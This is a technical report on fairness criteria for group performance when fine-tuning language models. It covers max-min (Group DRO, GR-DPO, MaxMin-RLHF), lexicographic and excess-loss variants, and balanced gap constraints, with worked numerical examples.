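# Fairness criteria for group performance in fine-tuning: the worst-off group, equal performance, and equal improvement over a reference policy

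## What group performance is and how fine-tuning changes it

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model, for instance to follow instructions, suit people's preferences or solve a class of problems. A model's users and their tasks can be divided into groups, such as speakers of different languages, residents of different countries, or mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Fine-tuning seldom changes the model's performance by the same amount for every group. Fairness criteria for group performance are rules for judging these differences or for training the model to reduce them.

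Suppose a company fine-tunes a model and tests it on two dialects of one language. Accuracy rises by 20 points for speakers of dialect A and by 2 points for speakers of dialect B. These gains alone don't show whether the training was fair. If A went from 40% to 60% and B from 88% to 90%, training mostly helped the dialect that the model had served badly, and the gap shrank from 48 points to 30. If A went from 70% to 90% and B from 40% to 42%, the same gains widened the gap from 30 points to 48 and left the worse-served dialect about where it was. Even the second case isn't clearly unfair, because 42% might be the best that any model of this kind could do for B.

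### Groups and averages

A group, in what follows, is a labelled subset of inputs or users whose performance someone measures separately. Groups may overlap, since one user can be both a Catalan speaker and a nurse. Group performance, written $J_g$, is the model's expected score on inputs from group $g$:

$$J_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_g,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r_g(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the group's distribution $D_g$, $y$ is the model's response, and $r_g$ is the response's score for that group, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, or a user's rating. The policy $\pi$ is a language model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt. Some researchers use loss or risk instead of scores, where lower is better.

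This report is about performance in this sense, which differs from the rate of favourable decisions that much of the older fairness literature studies. For example, a lending model could approve 30% of applicants in each of two groups but perform unequally, judging creditworthiness correctly 95% of the time in one group and 60% in the other.

Ordinary training maximises the average, $J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \sum_g p_g J_g(\pi)$, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the data. If a group with 90% of the prompts gains 5 points while a group with 10% loses 20, the average still goes up:

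$$0.9 \times (+5) + 0.1 \times (-20) = +2.5$$

Fine-tuning can raise average accuracy without improving every group. *PolyFact* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B, an open model, so that it recalls the same facts in different languages. Training on example answers raised accuracy by 1.3 points in the seven languages present in the training data and lowered it by 0.3 points in ten others. With every language weighted equally, accuracy rose by about 0.4 points overall, but only 10 of the 17 languages improved. On the same test, a reinforcement learning method raised accuracy by 8.4 points in the seven training languages and 5.9 points in the other ten.

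The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of groups. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested whether models give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical counterpart, before and after post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant). Averaged over the largest model in each of six families, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 94.5% in the seven languages with the most web text and from 65.3% to 62.5% in the 36 with the least. The well-resourced languages lost slightly more in percentage points. But measured as a share of the margin over guessing, which would score 50%, the low-resource languages lost about 18% and the well-resourced ones about 7%. Chen and Jumelet warn that the raw loss can mislead, and conclude that post-training harms low-resource languages more.

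### Learning from examples and from comparisons

Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses by raising the probability it gives them. A group with few examples has little influence on this training. Researchers often use the resulting model as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed model that serves as the starting point for the next stage and the baseline for its results.

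The next stage often uses comparisons. A person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The standard account of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers then train a reward model, a network whose scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. (For problems with checkable answers, a program that verifies the answer can take its place.)

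Pooling the comparisons loses information about groups. Suppose group A supplies 70% of the comparisons between two responses to a prompt and always picks $a$, while group B supplies the other 30% and always picks $b$. A single reward model without group information fits a reward difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in favour of $a$. It would fit the same difference to one population in which each person picks $a$ 70% of the time.

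Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, ran a small simulation of this problem with 60 artificial raters who liked concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model agreed with the raters' choices 46.9% of the time. Agreement by group was 56.2%, 41.2% and 40.3%, so the model did worse than random guessing for two of the groups. Using a separate reward model for each group raised agreement by 7.3, 27.6 and 32.8 points, and the group that had started with the highest agreement ended with the lowest. The paper calls that group the majority and attributes the disparity to its size, which is puzzling because the simulation put 20 raters in each group. The experiment tested only reward models and did not fine-tune a language model.

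### The KL penalty and the DPO loss

With a reward model in hand, the usual objective is to earn reward without straying far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero when they match. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Under the best policy for this objective, the probability of each response is its reference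 probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Rafailov and colleagues turned that formula around. If the best policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the policy, and developers can train on comparisons directly with no separate reward model. Their method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \ln \pi(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

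In each comparison, $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The term $s(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the chosen response is under the policy than under the reference policy, and $s(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected response. Their difference is the policy's shift towards the person's choice. Multiplying by $\beta$ converts this shift into a difference in reward, and $\sigma$ converts that into the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's choice. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small. The expectation averages over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, so a group with 90% of the comparisons supplies 90% of the terms.

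Before training starts, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $s(y_w)$ and $s(y_l)$ are both zero and every comparison has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Every group therefore starts with the same loss, however well or badly the reference policy serves it. A group's DPO loss tracks movement from the reference, so it can be low while the answers remain poor. Training also gives more weight to comparisons that the policy currently gets wrong, but this isn't enough to protect a neglected group in the 70/30 example, because the two groups' effects on the policy balance only once the reward difference reaches the same 0.85 as before.

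### What the penalty leaves open

Staying near the reference policy does not protect every group, as the 70/30 example shows. Suppose the reference gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy then favours $a$ by odds of $(7/3)^{10}$, about 4,800 to 1. Group A gets its preferred response almost always, up from half the time, and group B almost never. The average rises from 50% to 70%. The KL divergence is only about 0.69, so the penalty is 0.07, while the reward rises by 0.42. A larger $\beta$ reduces the harm to group B, which gets its response 30% of the time at $\beta = 1$. But at any finite $\beta$, group B is worse off than under the reference policy.

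*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that both DPO and the standard reward-model route cause this amplification, by several orders of magnitude, when subpopulations disagree. The paper traces it to the KL term, where one setting controls both how likely responses stay under the reference policy and how varied they are. Removing the term makes the problem worse because, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response.

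Closeness to the reference is also a poor measure of how good a policy is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a case with three responses and a fixed KL limit, where the reference policy splits nearly all its probability evenly between two of the responses. Standard training moves almost all the probability onto one of these two. A policy that moves almost all of it onto the other is just as close to the reference and gives users far more of what they value. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a guarantee for the whole population's average welfare guarantees nothing for subgroups, even when the method has the best possible worst-case guarantee among methods that serve everyone alike.

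The reference policy may itself be biased towards the majority. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning tends to overfit to majority behaviour. If so, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes that bias harder to remove in later training. To address this, the paper uses separate reference models for majority and minority users.

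Some training runs do not keep the model close to a fixed reference policy. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) resets the reference policy to the current model at the start of each iteration, and Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. In such cases, the checkpoint from which fine-tuning began can still serve as the reference policy for comparison.

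### Pareto improvement and the three goals

One policy is a Pareto improvement on another if it is worse for no group and better for at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy is a Pareto improvement on it. Both versions of the dialect case are Pareto improvements on the starting model. The 70/30 example at $\beta = 0.1$ is not, because it is worse for group B.

Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, always answering $a$ is Pareto optimal, as is always answering $b$ or any mixture of the two. But which policies are Pareto optimal depends on which policies are available, and groups compete only to the extent that one model can't serve them all at once. Brodkey and colleagues give a similar example with two equally common types of user who want opposite responses. Any fixed mixture yields an average of one half, while a policy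 that can condition on each user's type gives everyone what they want.

Where they do compete, something has to select among the Pareto-optimal policies. The max-min goal is to make the lowest group performance as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{g}\, J_g(\pi)$$

The balanced goal is to raise the average while keeping the difference between any two groups within a set limit $\varepsilon$:

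$$\max_{\pi}\, J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_g(\pi) - J_h(\pi)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } g, h$$

The relative-improvement goal is to make the smallest gain over the reference policy as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{g}\, \big[\,J_g(\pi) - J_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) divides each group's gain by the largest gain that group could have had, which can change the answer. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) states the balanced goal for reasoning tasks, but its $J$ includes the KL penalty, while $J$ here means performance alone.

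For the two dialects, each goal picks out a different number:

| Goal | A: 40→60, B: 88→90 | A: 70→90, B: 40→42 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | A's 60% | B's 42% |
| Balanced | a gap of 30 points | a gap of 48 points |
| Relative improvement | B's gain of 2 | B's gain of 2 |

To judge a policy from these numbers, we also need to know what other policies could have achieved. A gap between groups can also close through levelling down, when performance gets worse for the better-served group and improves for no one.

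### Two meanings of "group", and two methods called GRPO

The word "group" has a second, unrelated use in this literature. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

If one of four attempts at a problem is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right attempt gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The "group" here is the batch of four responses and has nothing to do with who asked the question. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in both senses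 and distinguishes them in a formal remark.

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) also abbreviate their method to GRPO. Their groups are sets of people or topics, and their method lowers the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Shyam Sundhar Ramesh is the first author of both that paper and *Multi-Task GRPO*, where GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. From here on, GRPO always has this second meaning, and the DPO version of the 2024 method is called GR-DPO.

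## Theory: maximising the performance of the worst-off group

The max-min goal, $\max_{\pi} \min_{g} J_g(\pi)$, ranks policies only by the performance of their worst-off group, so a policy that scores 60% and 61% on two dialects ranks above one that scores 59% and 95%.

In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests into one decision, this is called the egalitarian rule, which selects the option under which the worst-off person does best. John Rawls's difference principle, its best-known relative, permits inequalities of income, wealth and power only in the arrangement that does most for the least advantaged (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). Rawls put basic liberties and fair opportunity first, and he was writing about a society's institutions, which matter much more than a model's accuracy on a dialect. The machine-learning version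 also uses group averages, so it gives no priority to a badly served person in a well-served group.

### A game against an adversary

The minimum over groups is awkward to optimise directly, because a tiny change in the model can change which group is worst. A standard rewriting replaces it with a minimum over weights:

$$\min_g J_g(\pi) = \min_{q}\, \sum_g q_g J_g(\pi), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g = 1$$

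The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't fall below its smallest member, and putting all the weight on the worst group reaches that member. Training becomes a game in which a developer chooses the policy and an imaginary adversary chooses the group weights that make it look worst. Most of the literature states the game in losses, with $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for a group's loss:

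$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{q}\, \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The weights can also represent the mix of users after the model is released. If no group's loss exceeds 0.3, the average loss can't exceed 0.3 for any mix of those groups. The method is "distributionally robust" in this sense. It doesn't provide a guarantee for groups missing from the training data.

A toy model with one parameter between 0 and 1 shows how the max-min solution differs from ordinary training. Let group A's loss be $\theta^2$ and group B's be $(1-\theta)^2$, and let A supply 90% of the data. Ordinary training settles at $\theta = 0.1$, where A's loss is 0.01 and B's is 0.81. The max-min solution is $\theta = 0.5$, where both losses are 0.25. This protects B but raises the average loss over the data from 0.09 to 0.25.

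In the toy model, training with fixed weights of one half each would have reached the same answer. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, prove that suitable fixed weights always exist when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped in the parameters). But finding them takes as much work as solving the game. Developers often weight each group by the inverse of its size instead, which adjusts for how small a group is but not for how hard it is to learn.

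Without convexity, there may be no fixed group weights for which the max-min model minimises the weighted loss. Suppose there are only three possible models, with losses for the two groups of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The max-min choice is the third, whose worst-group loss is 0.6. If the first group has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, the three weighted losses are $1-w$, $w$ and 0.6. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at most 0.5, so minimising the weighted loss always selects one of the first two models, whose worst-group loss is 1. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with the same worst-group losses, 0.6 and 1.

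### The Group DRO loop

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, plays the game by adjusting the weights as training proceeds. Each round has four steps:

1. Measure every group's loss under the current model.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move.
3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they again sum to 1.
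4. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss.

For example, suppose two groups have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, each starts with a weight of 0.5, and $\eta = 1$. The multipliers are $e^{0.9} \approx 2.46$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so the weights become 1.23 and 0.82. Dividing by their total of 2.05 gives about 0.60 and 0.40. The next model update therefore weights the group with the higher loss about 1.5 times as heavily as the other.

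If the losses did not change, the ratio of the worse-served group's weight to the other group's would grow by the same factor of $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$ each round, and after ten rounds the worse-served group would hold 98% of the weight. In a successful run, its loss falls before then and the weights stop changing. The new weights depend only on the difference between the losses, so losses of 10.9 and 10.5 would produce the same weights as 0.9 and 0.5.

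Methods differ in how much they measure per round. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) gives a version that measures every group in every round, as above, and a simpler one that takes the next training example from the group with the highest current loss. Sagawa and colleagues use one example per step and adjust only the weight of that example's group before renormalising. They found that an earlier method, which switched to the worst group at every step, was sometimes unstable. Their own method added less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

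For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the average of the models visited over $T$ steps has a worst-group loss above the best possible by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Cutting this gap tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. Abernethy and colleagues improve the rate to $1/T$ with their version that measures every group, which requires a full pass over the data each round. Neither proof covers training all the layers of a neural network, because the loss isn't convex.

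Group DRO also has difficulty with large networks, which can memorise their training data and drive every group's training loss to nearly zero. This leaves almost no differences in loss for setting the group weights, even if one group does badly on new data. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needed strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the model fits its training data, such as stopping early. They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's number of examples and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $C = 1$, a group of 100 examples gets an extra 0.1 and a group of 10,000 gets 0.01. This gives the small group more weight in training because it is expected to do worse on new data.

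### Max-min preference fine-tuning

Two methods brought the max-min goal to preference fine-tuning in 2024. GR-DPO, by Ramesh and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss and takes its maximum over groups:

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{g}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$, and the prompt includes the group's name or a description of it. Each step draws a comparison at random from the whole dataset, computes its DPO loss $\ell$, and updates the weight $\alpha_g$ of the group it came from:

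$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\Big(\eta\, \frac{N}{N_g}\, \ell\Big)$$

The weights are then renormalised to sum to 1, and the model takes a gradient step scaled by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

 The factor $N/N_g$, the size of the whole dataset over the size of the group, makes up for how rarely a small group comes up. If group B supplies 100 of 1,000 comparisons, it appears in a tenth of the steps, and each appearance counts ten times. (The paper's algorithm prints $\ell$ without its minus sign, which would reverse both updates. The objective and the convergence proof both use the positive loss.)

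Ramesh and colleagues prove that their method converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ when the loss is convex, as it is when only a model's last layer is fine-tuned. They also prove that if the prompt identifies the group and the choice of policy is unrestricted, the policy that solves the ordinary KL-penalised objective also solves the max-min one. Each group then has its own prompts, so doing better for one group doesn't require doing worse for another. Max-min training can therefore make a difference only because real models share parameters across groups and learn from limited data.

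The other method, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trains a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then a single policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{u}\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. To form groups without labels, it assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. The resulting groups contain people with similar preferences and may not match languages or countries.

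Comparing rewards across groups requires care because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model would not change the choices it predicts, but it could change which group has the lowest reward, and therefore the max-min policy.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem on why one pooled reward model can't serve groups that disagree. The pooled model learns the groups' average preference, weighted by their share of the data. In the earlier 70/30 example, that average is 30 points from group A's true preference and 70 points from group B's. The theorem gives a lower bound on how much worse a policy trained with the pooled model does for a given group than a policy trained for that group alone. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.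 The last step of the proof drops a square, so the printed size of the bound is unreliable, but the corrected bound still grows in both cases.

The theorem gives a stronger reason to reject pooling than to adopt max-min. Its benchmark is a policy made for one group, and a shared max-min policy can also fall short of that. If the model can't tell the two groups apart in the 70/30 example, the max-min policy gives each group its preferred response half the time, while a policy made for B would give B its preferred response almost always. The theorem also doesn't rule out a single reward model that receives the group's name in the prompt, as in GR-DPO.

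### Mixing average and worst-case loss

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that pure max-min training can harm average performance, and propose a softened objective:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

The number $\chi$ runs from 0, which gives the ordinary average, to 1, which gives pure max-min. The fixed weights $\mu_g$ can be equal or follow the groups' shares of the data. In the game, the adversary must give each group a weight of at least $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. If two groups have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, with equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi = 0.5$, the adversary can put a weight of at most 0.75 on the first group, which leaves 0.25 for the second. Abernethy and colleagues also reach this objective by mixing a share of the whole population's data into each group's data.

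The toy model shows how $\chi$ behaves, with $\mu_g$ set to the data shares of 90% and 10%:

| $\chi$ | $\theta$ | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 0.45 or more | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Raising $\chi$ from 0 to 0.25 lowers B's loss by 0.35 and raises the average loss by 0.05. Raising it further to 0.45 lowers B's loss by another 0.21 and raises the average loss by another 0.11. Increases beyond 0.45 have no effect. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose $\chi$.

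Another compromise is to guarantee every group an adequate minimum and maximise the average above it. Rawls's argument from maximin reasoning is hard to use against this kind of alternative, because it requires that only one option have a worst outcome people could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* notes that this condition fails when the alternative also protects basic liberties and an adequate social minimum. By analogy, if 85% accuracy is good enough for a task, it isn't obvious that raising the worst-off group's accuracy from 90% to 91% should take priority over everything else.

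### What the optimum guarantees

Let $\pi^*$ be a max-min solution among a set of policies that includes the reference. Then for every group $h$,

$$J_h(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \min_g J_g(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \min_g J_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first inequality holds because no group scores below the minimum. The second holds because otherwise the reference would have been a better solution than $\pi^*$. So every group performs at least as well as the worst-off group did under the reference. That group therefore can't do worse than before, but any other group can, as long as it doesn't fall below that level.

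Suppose the reference scores 70% on dialect A and 40% on dialect B, and fine-tuning could produce either of two policies:

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 40% |
| Policy X | 56% | 55% |
| Policy Y | 88% | 54% |

The max-min choice is X. Compared with Y, it gives speakers of B one more point and speakers of A 32 fewer. Speakers of A also end 14 points below the reference, so X breaks the no-harm condition, which Y meets. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group without making any group worse off than under the reference has to add the no-harm condition as a separate constraint.

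The guarantee still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty is zero for the reference policy, which therefore remains a valid fallback. In practice the guarantee is weaker than in theory. If training stops two points short of the optimum, the lowest group score can end up two points below the lowest under the reference. With learned reward models, the guarantee applies to the learned rewards, which may be wrong. With GR-DPO, it applies to the DPO loss, which can be low even when the answers are poor.

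### Ties and the lexicographic rule

The max-min objective doesn't by itself rule out levelling down, although Abernethy and colleagues argue that max-min methods avoid it because they make a group worse off only when doing so helps the worst-off group. Suppose there are three groups, and no available policy can score above 50% for group C. Then a policy that scores 50% for every group and a policy that scores 50% for C and 80% and 90% for the other two are both max-min solutions.

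Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, press this objection for cases with more than two groups, where many solutions can share the same worst score and differ widely in the rest. Their reply is to apply the same idea again. Among the models with the lowest possible highest error, keep those with the lowest second-highest error, then those with the lowest third-highest error, and so on:

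$$\gamma_j = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{j-1}} L_{(j)}(h), \qquad \mathcal{H}_j = \{\,h \in \mathcal{H}_{j-1} : L_{(j)}(h) = \gamma_j\,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_0$ contains every available model and $L_{(j)}(h)$ is the $j$-th highest group error of model $h$. If one policy scores 50%, 60% and 95% on three groups and another scores 50%, 70% and 75%, they tie under max-min. The lexicographic rule favours the second policy because its second-lowest score is higher (70% versus 60%). Breaking the tie by average accuracy, as some earlier work did, would favour the first.

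When error rates are estimated, a small mistake can greatly change the rule's result. Diana and colleagues describe two classifiers that can be mixed randomly in any proportion. For illustration, suppose the first has errors of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 on three groups, and the second has errors of 0.52, 0 and 0.50. The exact solution is the first classifier alone, since any use of the second raises the highest error above 0.50. But if a developer overestimates the lowest achievable maximum as 0.51, an even mixture becomes acceptable, with errors of 0.51, 0.25 and 0.25. The rule selects this mixture because it has a much lower second-highest error, which the rule minimises next. An overestimate of 0.01 thus raises the third-highest error from 0 to 0.25.

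Diana and colleagues therefore define an approximate version of the rule that tolerates such errors. They give algorithms for it and prove that a solution on the training data carries over to new data when every group has enough samples. Language model evaluations also need some tolerance. With 500 test prompts per group and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of each group's accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points, so the evaluator has to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie.

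### Noisy groups and excess loss

Some groups have high losses that no training can remove. Suppose B's loss is stuck at 0.8, while A's is 0.5 and could fall to 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, the Group DRO loop multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ each round. After ten rounds B has 95% of the weight, even though only A can improve. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, warn that Group DRO can degenerate in this way into training for one dominating group.

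Preference data can easily produce this situation. If members of one group split 60/40 on every comparison, even a model that predicts those proportions exactly has an average loss of about 0.67, barely below the 0.69 at which DPO starts. For a group that splits 95/5, the lowest possible loss is about 0.20. Max-min training would keep favouring the divided group even after the model had reached the lowest possible loss for that group.

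Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_g\, \Big[\,L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta')\,\Big]$$

The difference is the group's excess loss, or regret. In the example where B's loss stays at 0.8, A's excess loss is 0.4 and B's is zero, so the weight moves to A.

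Their own illustration has two distributions of numbers and a model that must guess the mean of both with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6. One distribution always produces 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.5 and no guess can do well on it. The losses are squared errors:

| | Guess 0.3 | Guess 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the constant 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Loss on the coin flip | 0.29 | 0.26 |
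| Worst loss | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Worst excess loss | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss gives a guess of 0.6. This lowers the loss on the coin flip, which is mostly noise, by 0.03 and raises the loss on the constant by 0.21. Minimising the worst excess loss gives a guess of 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which minimising the worst excess loss does worse than ordinary max-min. Three models have losses on two distributions of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (just over 0.5, 0.4). Subtracting the lowest achievable losses, 0 and 0.4, gives worst excess losses of 0.6, 0.5 and just over 0.5, so the excess-loss rule selects the second model. Ordinary max-min selects the third, which is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the second. Excess loss does worse here because its benchmark for the first distribution comes from a model that fails completely on the second.

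Excess loss also takes more computation, because a group's lowest achievable loss isn't known in advance. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate it by training one model per group, then run the same game over weights, using the differences between each group's loss and its estimated minimum. For convex losses this converges at nearly the best possible rate. For a language model tested in 17 languages, it would mean 17 extra fine-tuning runs. Subtracting the loss of one common baseline takes less computation, but Mo and colleagues observe that in linear regression this pulls the solution towards the baseline, so the result is sound only if the baseline is.

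The lowest achievable loss also depends on the developer's base model and data. It may be high for a language because the text is ambiguous, or because the base model was trained on little of it and its tokenizer splits the words badly. Excess loss doesn't distinguish between these cases. If a model scores 42% on a dialect and no fine-tuning of the same base model could do better, the dialect's excess loss is zero, and the method gives its speakers no further priority. Ordinary max-min would keep giving them weight, though only a better base model or more data could help them.

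## Theory: equal performance across groups

The balanced goal maximises average performance while keeping the gap between any two groups within a limit $\varepsilon$. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh and colleagues apply it to $K$ reasoning tasks, treating each task as a group and weighting all groups equally in the average, whatever their share of the data. If scores run from 0 to 1, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 requires all groups to perform equally, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint, which leaves ordinary training on the average.

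A limit on gaps doesn't guarantee good performance, since a model that gets every answer wrong satisfies it perfectly. The average has to push the scores up, and a tight limit can get in its way. Suppose that learning dialect A also helps the model a little with dialect B. A's score can be anything up to 90%, and when it is $a$, the best possible score for B is $40 + a/5$. The balanced goal then gives these results:

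| Allowed gap $\varepsilon$ | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points | 62.5% | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| 20 points | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| 32 points or more | 90% | 58% | 74% |

Exact equality lowers performance by 40 points for speakers of A and by 8 points for speakers of B, even though the limit should protect B.

### How a group can get a negative weight

The usual way to handle a constraint is to charge a price for breaking it. For each ordered pair of groups, let $\mu_{kj} \ge 0$ be the price of each point by which group $k$'s lead over group $j$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The objective with these prices included is the Lagrangian:

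$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\mu)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_k(\pi)-\sum_{k,j}\mu_{kj}\,\big(J_k(\pi)-J_j(\pi)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Collecting everything that multiplies $J_k$ gives the group's effective weight in training:

$$z_k=\frac{1}{K}-\sum_j\mu_{kj}+\sum_j\mu_{jk}$$

Each group starts with a weight of $1/K$. When one group's lead over another is excessive, weight moves from the leading group to the trailing one. The weights therefore always sum to 1, but an individual weight can be negative.

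With two groups and A ahead, the weights are $\tfrac12-\mu$ for A and $\tfrac12+\mu$ for B. In the dialect example, each extra point of allowed gap raises the average by 0.75 points, so $\mu = 0.75$ at the solution, A's weight is −0.25 and B's is 1.25. Raising A's score by 10 points also raises B's by 2, which subtracts 2.5 from the objective and adds 2.5 back, so the solution stays where it is. In training, a negative weight reverses the update and makes right answers for A less likely.

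### Keeping the weights non-negative

Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by allowing only weights of zero or more. Their objective becomes a game against an adversary, as in Group DRO, with an added term for uneven weights:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{z\ge 0,\ \sum_k z_k=1}\ \sum_k z_k J_k(\pi)+\varepsilon\,\Omega(z),\qquad \Omega(z)=\frac12\sum_k\Big|z_k-\frac1K\Big|$$

$\Omega$ measures how much weight the adversary has moved away from an even split. For two groups with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, $\Omega$ is 0.3. To derive it, Ramesh and colleagues treat weight as goods shipped from some groups to others. Many sets of prices produce the same weights, and the smallest total price equals the total amount shipped.

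The adversary wants a low total and pays $\varepsilon$ for each unit of weight it moves. Moving weight is therefore worthwhile only when it comes from a group more than $\varepsilon$ ahead of the worst-off group. Working out the adversary's best choice turns the objective into

$$\frac1K\sum_k \min\big(J_k(\pi),\ J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)+\varepsilon\big)$$

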